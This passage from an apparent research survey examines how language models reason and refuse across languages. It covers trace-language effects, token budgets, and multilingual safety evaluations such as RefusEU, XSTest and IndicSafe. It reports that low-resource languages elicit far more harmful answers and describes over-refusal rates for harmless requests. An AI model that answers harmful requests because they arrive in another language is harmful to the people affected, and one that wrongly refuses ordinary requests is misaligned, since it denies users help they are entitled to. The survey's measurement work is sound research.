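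*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions in English and changed only the language of the reasoning trace, so the model did not have to understand questions in other languages. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in Swahili or Telugu, its average accuracy fell from 62.4% on the easiest PolyMath problems to 2.0% on the medium ones. When it reasoned in English, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 53.6%.

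To find out how the reasoning failed, the researchers turned correct English solutions into graphs, where each point is a result the solution needs and the arrows show which results depend on which. GPT-5.4 then checked which of these results a trace had established. In one problem, a quarter of 1,000 items had been placed, which left 750, and the next step was to take a third of those. The Swahili trace never calculated the 750 and took a third of 250 instead.

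On the medium problems, Qwen3-4B's traces established 78% of the necessary results in English and 74% in French, but 12% in Swahili and 19% in Telugu. GPT-5.4 judged 69% of the relevant steps in Swahili to be harmful, compared with 4% in English. Harmful steps contradicted earlier results, repeated themselves or contained similar faults.

A token limit affected these results too. Zhang and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,192 on the medium ones, in every language. The model solved 53.6% of the medium problems in English under that limit, and 74.7% when Kang and colleagues allowed it 32,768 tokens. The two studies also used different prompts, but the tighter limit probably cut off many traces even in English. If Telugu takes about seven times as many tokens as English for the same text, a limit of 8,192 would leave a Telugu trace as much room as about 1,170 tokens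 in English.

In Swahili, the main problem seems to have been repetition. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that checks each trace a quarter of the way to the token limit. If the latest text is repeating itself without adding new mathematics, the program discards the trace and the model starts again. On the medium problems, this raised accuracy from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu, while total token use for the two languages rose by 2%. The model could therefore solve many of these problems in Swahili within the limit, but it often got stuck repeating itself. The small gain in Telugu would be expected if those traces needed more tokens than the limit allowed, although the model may also reason badly in Telugu without repeating itself.

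Barua and colleagues found the same fault in a 70B model. Failures to produce a proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of its errors on contest problems when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the question.

### Both failures in one model

Zhang and colleagues also tested all four combinations of question and trace language, a comparison Zhu and Wang later proposed for a more controlled experiment. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

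| Question language | Trace language | Low difficulty | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 92.8% | 53.6% | 41.6% |
| English | Swahili | 52.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Swahili | English | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Swahili | Swahili | 24.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| English | Telugu | 72.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | English | 68.0% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 49.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

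On the easiest problems, the model's accuracy fell by 69 points when the question was in Swahili, and by 40 when the question was in English but the model reasoned in Swahili. On the medium problems, the losses were 28 and 54 points respectively. In Telugu, the two losses were about equal on the easiest problems, but on the others, reasoning in Telugu lowered accuracy much more than asking in Telugu did. Each figure comes from only 125 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the differences here are far larger.

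The two explanations are compatible, since a model can both misread Swahili and reason poorly in it. Kang and colleagues' models reasoned in English, so their study could not reveal failures of reasoning in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used English questions, which ruled out misreadings of Swahili. Barua and colleagues varied the trace language and found both problems.

Training can also improve a model's reasoning in English while harming its reasoning in other languages. Barua and colleagues compared two versions of a Qwen2.5 model, one of which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. On contest problems in other languages, the extra training raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 29.3% when the models reasoned in English, but lowered it from 6.0% to 1.7% when they were supposed to reason in the language of the question. Some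 of that drop came from a scoring rule, since the version with extra training often slipped back into English and answers with reasoning in the wrong language counted as incorrect.

The language a model reasons in determines which failure matters more to a user. When someone asks in Swahili and lets the model reason in English, a wrong answer is more likely to come from misunderstanding the question. Poor reasoning is likely to be the larger problem for someone who needs the trace in Swahili, at least on questions that need many steps. All these experiments used open models with at most 70B parameters, and larger models may well understand Swahili better.

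### The cost of each trace language

A trace in the user's language lets the user follow and check the reasoning, which matters in teaching, for example. But Qi and colleagues found that forcing the 32B DeepSeek model to use the required language lowered its average accuracy on contest problems from 25.5% to 17.0%. Another 32B model, Skywork-OR1, fell from 44.8% to 29.6%. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek gained 1.5 points and Skywork-OR1 lost 3.5, so accuracy suffers mainly on harder questions. Further training on 100 translated examples made a smaller model use the required language far more often, but its accuracy still fell.

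Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar drop in accuracy on general-knowledge questions. When they asked a 14B DeepSeek model to think in Yoruba, it wrote 9% of its sentences in Yoruba and answered 31% of the questions correctly. When they forced it to begin in Yoruba, it wrote 75% of its sentences in Yoruba, and its accuracy fell to 23%.

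One compromise is to reason in English and answer in the user's language. This way, Zhang and colleagues' model solved 48.0% of the medium problems when it was supposed to answer in Swahili, and 46.4% for Telugu, close to the 53.6% it solved when it reasoned and answered in English. But it answered in the requested language only 30% of the time for Swahili and 22% for Telugu. Users who don't know English also couldn't read the reasoning.

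Reasoning in English can introduce translation mistakes. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave when it reasoned in English about questions in other languages. On grade-school mathematics, translation mistakes caused up to 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and as few as 30% in high-resource ones. On difficult science questions, the range was 33% to 44%. Where accuracy is high, these shares of wrong answers represent few questions. Kang and colleagues reached a consistent finding using a different method.

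Saji and colleagues argue that a model reasoning in the language of the question would have avoided these mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. On the easiest Swahili problems, Qwen3-4B scored 24.0% whether it reasoned in Swahili or English, and on the easiest Telugu problems it did worse reasoning in Telugu than in English. A model that cannot translate a sentence correctly may not understand it well enough to reason about it in the original language either. Reasoning in the user's language might help more with larger models, or with questions whose meaning is hard to translate into English.

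### Unequal accuracy with equal effort

An accuracy gap does not show that a model reasoned less in the weaker language. When Barua and colleagues' 32B model reasoned in English, its responses to contest problems averaged between 10,700 and 11,700 tokens for each of the nine languages the questions were asked in. Since all these traces were in English, the model came close to meeting the standard of equal adjusted trace length, yet it was much less accurate on questions in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. It may even have put too little effort into those questions, since they were harder for it and it did not reason longer about them.

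Accuracy can differ between languages even when the reasoning is identical. Zhao and colleagues took reasoning traces that a model had written for a question in one language, paired them with the same question in another language, and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy still depended on the question's language, so some of the gap must arise in how the model uses the reasoning.

A model can also be equally accurate in two languages but answer different questions correctly in each. Zhao and colleagues measured consistency between two languages as the number of questions a model answers correctly in both, divided by the number it answers correctly in at least one. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each language, and they are the same 80, its consistency is 1. If only 60 are the same, it answers all 100 correctly in at least one language, so its consistency is 0.6, and the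 other 40 questions get a right answer in one language and a wrong answer in the other. Consistency was higher between related languages, such as English and German.

A longer trace in a weaker language also doesn't show that the model is overthinking. Barua and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on English traces and had it reason in ten languages. Accuracy was lower where the traces had more tokens, with a correlation of −0.82, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when they measured length in bytes. They conclude that the differences come mainly from scripts and tokenizers. Bytes are an uneven measure too, but the correlation is weak evidence about effort because it nearly disappears when the unit changes.

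Counting the reasoning steps in a model's trace avoids the problem of units. Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count how often QwQ-32B checked its work, divided a problem into smaller goals, abandoned a failing approach or worked backwards from the desired result. All four were more common when the model reasoned in English than in the language of the question. This suggests that the trace language affects the kind of effort as well as the amount, although GPT-4o-mini may simply recognise these steps more easily in English.

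Cutting a trace short may also do more harm in some languages than in others. Zhao and colleagues shortened traces or inserted errors into them and measured how much the answers changed. Answers depended more on the trace in languages other than English, and less on it in larger models. A token limit could therefore disadvantage these languages in two ways, because it cuts off more of the reasoning and the answers depend more on that reasoning.

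The cause of an accuracy gap determines whether more thinking could close it. A larger token budget might help the Telugu traces that were cut off at the token limit, but a model that has misread a Swahili question would use the extra tokens to work on the wrong problem.

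## What extra thinking gains in each language

Whether a larger token budget would narrow an accuracy gap between languages depends on how accuracy in each language changes as the budget grows. An accuracy-against-budget curve plots a(B), the share of problems a model answers correctly using at most B tokens. Raising the limit from B to B′ gains a(B′) − a(B), and dividing that gain by the number of extra tokens gives the slope. Extra tokens produce many more correct answers where the curve is steep, but only add cost and waiting time where it is flat.

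The slope matters for fairness because two languages with the same budget can be at different points on their curves. If English is on the flat part of its curve and Thai is still rising, a higher limit for Thai narrows the gap without making anyone's answers worse. If both curves are flat, the budget is not causing the gap. For this reason, Zhu and Wang argue that researchers should report the whole curve instead of accuracy at one budget.

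### Where the curves rise

Goyal and Ray measured these curves for Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, and found that one long run per trace is enough. Let G(t) be the share of traces that are correct and have given their answer by token t. A higher limit rescues exactly those traces whose correct answer arrives between the old limit and the new one, so

gain = G(B′) − G(B).

In 540,000 new runs with real limits, the predictions for the largest gain in each of three languages were off by 0.65 percentage points on average. The table shows these gains, which come from multiplying the limit by the language's tokenization premium.

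| Trace language | Limits compared | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain per 100 extra tokens | Gain from scaling a 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 192 and 299 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Thai | 256 and 652 | 38.9 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Swahili | 128 and 248 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

Extra thinking raised accuracy most in Thai overall, but raised it about three times as much per token in German. If a provider had few tokens to allocate and cared only about the number of correct answers, it would give them to German first. Above 1,024 tokens, any gains in the three languages were too small to justify the extra tokens, even though accuracy in Swahili was still low.

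Changing the language a model reasons in can improve accuracy more than letting it reason for longer. With 256 tokens, the model solved 6.2% of the Thai problems when it reasoned in Thai and 47.8% when it first translated them into English. Its best accuracy when reasoning in Thai, at any token budget, was also about 47.8%.

The formula works only if the model is not told its limit. In a separate test, Goyal and Ray kept the real limit at 2,048 tokens but varied the limit stated in the prompt. Accuracy in Thai was 63.2% when the stated limit was 128 tokens and 58.1% when it was 2,048. The other three comparisons showed no clear effect, so this may not be a general rule, but a stated limit can evidently change how a model reasons as well as where it stops.

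A larger token budget sometimes helps a high-resource language most. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) tested small vision-language models on multiple-choice questions. Doubling the token budget raised accuracy by 17.3 points in English and 8.5 in Chinese, but by only one or two points in most other languages. Many English traces had apparently run out of tokens before giving a usable answer. Giving every language the same increase would therefore have helped English speakers most, because the old limit had lowered accuracy most in English.

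### Longer thinking about questions in other languages

In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) tested s1, a family of reasoning models made by training Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 English reasoning examples. The models solved grade-school problems in ten languages other than English, with budgets from 500 to 8,000 thinking tokens. Raising the budget improved average accuracy by 9.4 points for the 14B model but only 1.8 points for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so the benefit of longer thinking seems to depend on the model's capability.

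The traces were almost entirely in English. For questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English. Most of the others quoted a phrase from the question and worked out its meaning. In one Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, the model quoted the words for "half of that", worked through what "that" referred to, and examined how a different wording would have changed the answer. So extra thinking can sometimes correct a misunderstanding, if the model is proficient enough in the language to detect that a phrase is unclear.

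Yong and colleagues also made the models continue past the point where they would have stopped, by adding the word "Wait" to the trace. This made the 32B model's traces 55% longer on average but raised its average accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.8%. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.8% in Swahili and from 65.6% to 68.4% in Telugu, but fell by an average of 0.4 points in the other nine languages, including English. A provider could have achieved nearly all the benefit by extending only the Swahili and Telugu traces. The evidence is thin, however, because the four-point gain in Swahili amounts to ten problems, and the 7B model became slightly less accurate in both languages when it continued.

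The gain from extra thinking also depends on the subject. On science and technology questions, the larger budget raised accuracy by 11.5 points. On medical questions, accuracy was 73.0% with 500 tokens, 73.8% with 4,000 and 71.0% with 8,000. On an English test about food customs around the world, longer thinking made the answers considerably worse. A provider therefore can't use a curve measured on mathematics to decide how much thinking to allow for a medical question in any language.

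### Why longer traces go with lower accuracy

In another experiment, Yong and colleagues made the 14B model reason in each of 11 languages about questions in all 11. The model tended to be less accurate when it reasoned in languages that used more tokens, with a correlation of −0.811. Reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as many tokens as in French.

The effect of longer thinking on accuracy has to be measured within each language, so the correlation across languages does not show that longer thinking made the model do worse. In a hypothetical example, raising the budget from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises accuracy in language A from 80% to 90%, and raising it from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raises accuracy in language B from 50% to 60%. Longer thinking helps in both languages, even though language B has longer traces and lower accuracy.

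Yong and colleagues think tokenization is a very likely reason for the longer traces. The premiums given earlier allow a rough check. The Telugu premium in the table below is for the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, which s1 uses, and the others are for the closely related Qwen3 tokenizer. In each row, the questions and traces are in the same language.

| Language | Tokens per trace | Premium | Adjusted trace length | Accuracy |
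|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,553 | 1.00 | 1,553 | 94.4% |
| German | 1,480 | 1.56 | 949 | 89.2% |
| Thai | 2,245 | 2.55 | 880 | 86.4% |
| Telugu | 6,047 | 7.02 | 861 | 54.4% |
| Swahili | 4,526 | 1.94 | 2,333 | 44.4% |

Telugu has the longest traces in tokens and the shortest after adjustment. Its adjusted length is close to Thai's, but its accuracy is 32 points lower. The true adjusted lengths are probably greater, especially in Telugu, because these premiums come from ordinary prose. Even so, the length of the Telugu traces in tokens is a poor measure of how much the model reasoned.

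Swahili traces, by contrast, remain about 50% longer than English ones after adjustment, so tokenization cannot be the whole explanation. But the extra length may result from failure rather than cause it. A model that cannot find the answer tends to keep going or repeat itself, as Zhang and colleagues' model did in Swahili, and repeating itself until it reaches the limit produces a long trace and a wrong answer. To find out whether the extra length does harm, researchers would have to stop some Swahili traces earlier and see whether accuracy rose.

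### Curves for competition problems

Grade-school problems need little reasoning, so the gains from extra thinking level off early. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) tested two DeepSeek models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, on 30 problems from the AIME contest in six languages that all use the Latin alphabet. It treated Vietnamese and Tagalog as low-resource languages and English, German, Italian and Portuguese as high-resource ones.

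To plot the curve, the researchers asked the model for an answer after every 32 tokens of reasoning, up to 10,000 tokens. They kept these requests out of the reasoning trace, so the requests did not affect the reasoning that followed. Whenever the model tried to finish, they added a sentence in the same language telling it to rethink the problem from scratch.

The Llama model's accuracy rose with longer reasoning in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but more in the high-resource ones. Its low-resource gain is hard to interpret because the model often switched to English partway through, especially in Vietnamese and Tagalog. The Qwen model kept to the required language more often, and Bajpai and Chakraborty report that its accuracy in the low-resource languages hardly improved with longer reasoning.

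Their remedy for the Qwen model, initial thought transfer, changes only how the model begins its reasoning. For each problem, they sampled 100 English openings of 32 tokens each and trained the model to produce them. They used no correct answers or text in the other languages. The idea came from their finding that in low-resource languages, a model's openings vary more between attempts and are less similar to its English ones. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

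| Language | Before, 2,000 tokens | Before, 8,000 tokens | After, 2,000 tokens | After, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.4% | 17.8% | 25.7% | 34.4% |
| Portuguese | 18.6% | 14.1% | 11.3% | 34.0% |
| Italian | 9.6% | 17.1% | 18.8% | 34.7% |
| German | 13.8% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| Vietnamese | 6.9% | 9.1% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| Tagalog | 4.3% | 10.9% | 7.7% | 34.9% |

After the training, accuracy rose more steeply with the thinking budget in every language. At 8,000 tokens, the gap between English and Tagalog disappeared, but the gap between English and Vietnamese grew from about 9 points to 18.

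These figures only weakly support the claim that extra thinking helps less in low-resource languages. Before the training, going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens raised average accuracy by 4.4 points in the two low-resource languages and by 2.4 in the four high-resource ones. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so neither gain means much. The training results are also weak because Bajpai and Chakraborty tested on the same 30 problems that the training openings came from. A variant trained on openings in all four high-resource languages scored zero in German at 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, which suggests the method is unstable.

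### Answers from part of a trace

Goyal and Ray tested Qwen3-8B in German with a 128-token limit. Its accuracy was 2.6% when the limit cut it off and 25.7% when they made it answer on reaching the limit. In many cases, the model could already give the right answer before it had finished writing out its reasoning.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how early this happens in 11 languages. They had DeepSeek models reason in the language of the question, split each trace into sentences, kept only a fraction r of them, and made the model answer from what was left. On grade-school problems they increased r from 0 to 1 in steps of 10%. If a(r) is the accuracy with a fraction r of the trace, their main measure is the area under the curve,

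A = ∫₀¹ a(r) dr.

The area is large if the model can answer correctly from a small part of its trace. The following results for three languages are invented.

| Part of the trace shown | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Half | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Area | 0.725 | 0.400 | 0.363 |

A's accuracy averages 0.60 over the first half of the trace and 0.85 over the second, so the area under its curve is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.725. B ends with the same accuracy as A but reaches it only after most of its trace. C's curve has the same shape as A's but is half as high. A small area can therefore mean that correct answers come late, as in B, or that few answers are correct, as in C.

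A trace may also contain the answer in writing, in which case the model only has to copy it. Liu and colleagues define g(r) as the share of correctly answered problems for which the answer already appears in the visible part. Their latent reasoning score,

L = ∫₀¹ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr,

gives less weight to such cases. If the answer appears in none of A's traces at the start, a quarter of them at the halfway point and all of them at the end, the values to average are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the score is 0.40.

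The table gives the results for the 32B model.

| Language | Area, grade-school problems | Latent reasoning score, same problems | Area, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

On the grade-school problems, cutting traces short would reduce accuracy less in English than in Swahili. In English, French and Chinese, the model gave the right answer about a fifth of the time without any reasoning trace. On the competition problems, the model almost never reached the right answer early in any language, so a tight limit on reasoning would hurt all users.

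It is less clear how much of the Swahili result comes from late answers, because the model also makes more mistakes in Swahili with its full trace, which lowers the area as it does for language C. The latent score is 71% of the area in English and 79% in Swahili, so the model's early successes did not depend more on having the answer already written out in Swahili than in English.

The areas are also calculated over fractions of a trace instead of tokens. The 32B model averaged 20.3 sentences per grade-school trace in Swahili and 9.2 in French, so half of an average Swahili trace has more sentences than an entire average French one. Curves plotted against the number of sentences would probably show a wider gap between the two languages than the areas do.

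Some of the early answers may come from memory, because these problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took problems that the 32B model could solve without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. Without a trace, the model gave the old answer to 32% of the altered problems in English and 37% in Swahili. These figures are upper limits on recall from memory, since about a tenth of the changes did not change the correct answer.

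Another model, Nemotron-32B, often wasted thinking on grade-school problems by writing the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then continuing to reflect on it. Its area was 0.88 in English but 0.34 in Swahili. Stopping it early would save many tokens in English with little loss of accuracy, but a limit chosen from the English results could be badly wrong for Swahili.

### Steps, doubts and self-checks

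Two traces of the same length can differ in content. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measured 16 features of reasoning traces that four small models wrote in ten languages. The features included the number of steps, the share of steps that checked earlier work and the share that expressed uncertainty. GPT-4o labelled the steps, and native speakers mostly agreed with its labels on a very small sample.

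For each feature and language, they fitted the model

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a trace is above or below the average for that feature. They reported how much the predicted accuracy changes between z = −1 and z = +1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it rises from 62% to 82%, a difference of about 20 points.

The difference for the number of steps was close to zero, both in English and in the other languages combined. This fits the earlier finding that trace length is a poor guide to accuracy. Expressions of uncertainty were usually associated with wrong answers, except in English on the easier of two mathematics tests, where they were weakly associated with right ones. A separate analysis that grouped traces by content found a similar pattern on that test. English traces that reconsidered the meaning of the problem were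 correct more often, while Bengali traces that questioned the problem statement were correct less often.

On the easier test, self-checking was also associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. In one problem, a man sells one DVD to each of three customers, two to each of the next two and none to the last three. In English, the model checked the number of customers once and gave the correct answer, 7. In Swahili, it kept returning to points it had already settled and answered 10. Training that rewards checking because it works in English could therefore encourage this kind of loop in Swahili.

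Ki and colleagues also had the models write 32 traces for each competition problem, then picked one by a single feature. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 45.8% when the trace was picked at random, 39.0% when it was the one with the most steps, and 54.9% when it was the one with the largest share of steps that supported the conclusion, directly or indirectly. The longest of 32 attempts at one problem is an extreme case, and often one in which the reasoning has gone wrong, so the drop to 39.0% need not conflict with the near-zero association above.

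### Too little thinking, too much, or the wrong problem

A wrong answer can come from thinking too little, from thinking too long or from misreading the question. A developer who knows the correct answers can tell these causes apart by rerunning the questions under different conditions.

| Cause | What the new runs would show | Allocation it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Too little thinking | Accuracy rises with a higher limit | More tokens, with the limit multiplied by the trace language's premium |
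| Too much thinking | The model answers correctly from part of its trace but not from all of it | An earlier stop, or a restart when the text repeats itself |
| A misread question | Accuracy hardly changes with the limit but rises with a correct translation | Computation spent on translating or clarifying the question first |

More tokens are the right remedy for the Thai traces that stopped at 256 tokens, and may also be the right remedy for Telugu traces on competition problems. Training can also increase the gain from a larger token budget, as *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found for low-resource African languages.

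Showing that a model thought too long is harder, because a long trace that ends in a wrong answer might have been just as wrong if it had stopped earlier. The forced answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment make it possible to check. If a model gives the right answer halfway through and the wrong one at the end, the second half of its reasoning led it astray. If it is right at both points, the second half only wasted tokens.

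Yong and colleagues' 14B model probably struggles in Swahili mainly because it misreads the questions. It solved 84.0% of the problems when the question was in English and the trace in Swahili, but only 59.6% when the question was in Swahili and the trace in English. None of the 11 trace languages gave a better result on the Swahili questions. Kang and colleagues' detector, described in the previous section, could identify which questions to translate.

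One common way to use extra computation is to have the model answer a question several times and take the most frequent answer. This works best when the attempts make different mistakes, so it may not help if the model misreads a word the same way every time. In *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs*, a vote among eight attempts lowered one model's accuracy on Chinese questions by 2.8 points, apparently because the attempts shared the same errors.

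All three causes can occur in one language, and even in one set of questions. A flat curve may mean that no question gains from more thinking, or that a higher limit corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. In the second case, a single budget for all Swahili questions would be too small for some and too large for others, so the budget has to depend on the question as well as the language.

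## Whether safety behaviour and refusals hold across languages

The experiments described so far used questions with right answers. Models also have to decide which requests to answer, and developers train them, mostly in English, to refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help with fraud. If a model decides whether to refuse by reasoning about the request, differences in its reasoning between languages could make it less safe or less helpful in some of them.

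### Two kinds of error

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called wrongful refusal or over-refusal. In the following invented example, a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 30 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
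| Harmful requests answered | 5% | 30% |
| Harmless requests refused wrongly | 5% | 30% |

The overall refusal rate is the same, but the model makes each mistake six times as often in B, so speakers of B get more dangerous answers and less help with ordinary requests. Zafar and colleagues would call this disparate mistreatment, because the error rates differ between groups.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If a share h of them is harmful, and the model refuses harmful requests at rate r₁ and harmless ones at rate r₂, then

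overall refusal rate = h·r₁ + (1 − h)·r₂.

When only 1% of requests are harmful, which is closer to ordinary use, the refusal rates in the example become 5.9% in A and 30.4% in B, and nearly all the refusals are wrongful. Researchers therefore have to measure the two errors separately.

Refusal consistency is the degree to which a model makes the same choice to refuse or answer a request in every language. Equal error rates do not guarantee it, because the model may make mistakes on different requests in each language. Consistency also does not show that a model refuses the right requests, since a model that refused everything would be perfectly consistent. Most studies report error rates for each language and do not compare outcomes request by request.

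A model that barely knows a language may fail to give a harmful answer because it misunderstands the request or produces unusable text, not because it refuses. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes tests in which models read translated pages and had to reply in the page's language. Of 200 harmless replies examined in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were failed outputs or objections to the language. Among larger open models and commercial ones, genuine refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9%, depending on the language. A small model may therefore look safe in a language because it cannot do what the user asks, and become more dangerous as its command of the language improves.

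### Harmful answers in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduced RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages. It has 1,400 requests per language, spread evenly over 14 categories of harm. Two automatic classifiers judged the models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the English requests, 33.65% of the Slovenian ones and 34.55% of the Latvian ones. For the 70B version, the rates were 3.29% in English, 7.43% in Slovenian and 5.64% in Latvian. The larger model did somewhat worse in English, but its rates varied far less across the three languages.

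To find out which training data makes refusals hold across languages, the researchers took altered versions of both models that no longer refused reliably and trained them with direct preference optimization. This method uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was always a refusal. The table gives the share of test requests that received a harmful answer.

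| Training | Examples | 8B, high-resource languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

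The results for the 70B model support the researchers' conclusion that training in English alone is not enough. After English-only training, the model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of the English requests but 13.54% of the Slovak requests and 19.80% of the Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages cut the Slovak rate to 0.71% and the Slovenian rate to 1.47%.

The results for the 8B model fit this conclusion less well. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training in all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their figures for the 8B model it gave the highest average of the four options, 3.52%, compared with 2.52% after English-only training. However, after English-only training the 8B model often replied in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

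The amount of data may explain part of the difference between the options, since the set with all 12 languages had 12 times as many examples as the English one. An English set of the same size would have separated the effect of more languages from that of more examples. The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time with equal amounts of data, and English worked well. The model trained on English gave harmful answers to 6.16% of Latvian requests, compared with 8.07% for the model trained on Latvian. The Latvian-trained model gave harmful answers to 35.00% of English requests. Safety training seems to transfer better from a language the model handles well, even to one it handles poorly.

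Multilingual training had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multilingual exam-style test, the 70B model's average score fell from 72.97 to 72.73 after training in all 12 languages, and the 8B model's fell from 52.35 to 52.04. The training's effect on wrongful refusals is less clear. RefusEU contains only harmful requests, and the training rewarded only refusals, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

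A correct refusal can also be of little use to the person who receives it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any of the 12 languages, but it almost always replied in English with the same one-sentence apology. A Latvian speaker who doesn't read English would not learn that the model had refused.

Newer commercial models can refuse harmful requests at very consistent rates across languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine arrangements of languages. English isn't always the safest language. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese, perhaps because their Chinese developer did more of the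 safety training in Chinese.

### Refusals of harmless requests

There is less evidence on wrongful refusals, but it suggests large differences between models. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found that an early 7B Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% of these prompts in most of the languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates.

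*HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages, and counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44%), and nearly all of these were in Zulu (eight) or Swahili (six). GPT-5.4 refused about two questions in total, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

GPT-4o's over-refusal rate is 2.00% in Zulu, higher than its overall rate, so general claims of low over-refusal should be treated with caution. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests. Averages like these do not show how a model behaves in a particular language such as Zulu.

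A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still refuse many harmless requests. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to be safer, which differed only in which parts of the model the training could change. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, the two versions gave harmful answers at similar rates, 1.90% and 1.63%. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, one version wrongly refused 52.0% and the other 6.4%, compared with 4.4% before training. XSTest is in English, so it is unknown whether the increase was larger in other languages.

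### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might fail to refuse because it does not detect that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) investigates the cause of such failures in Sarvam-30B, the Indian reasoning model whose tokenizer treats Indian languages relatively evenly. It uses pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

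For each language, they subtracted the model's average activation for the harmless requests from its average for the harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that represents harm. They compared the directions for two languages by their cosine,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Near the middle of the network, the cosine averaged 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The model therefore recognises harm in much the same way in all six languages, just as other models represent difficulty in much the same way in 21.

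Kompella and Mahajan then compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it answered. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harm, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer, and was largest in the last layers. Recognising harm and refusing thus appear to be separate steps, and a model can recognise harm but still fail to refuse.

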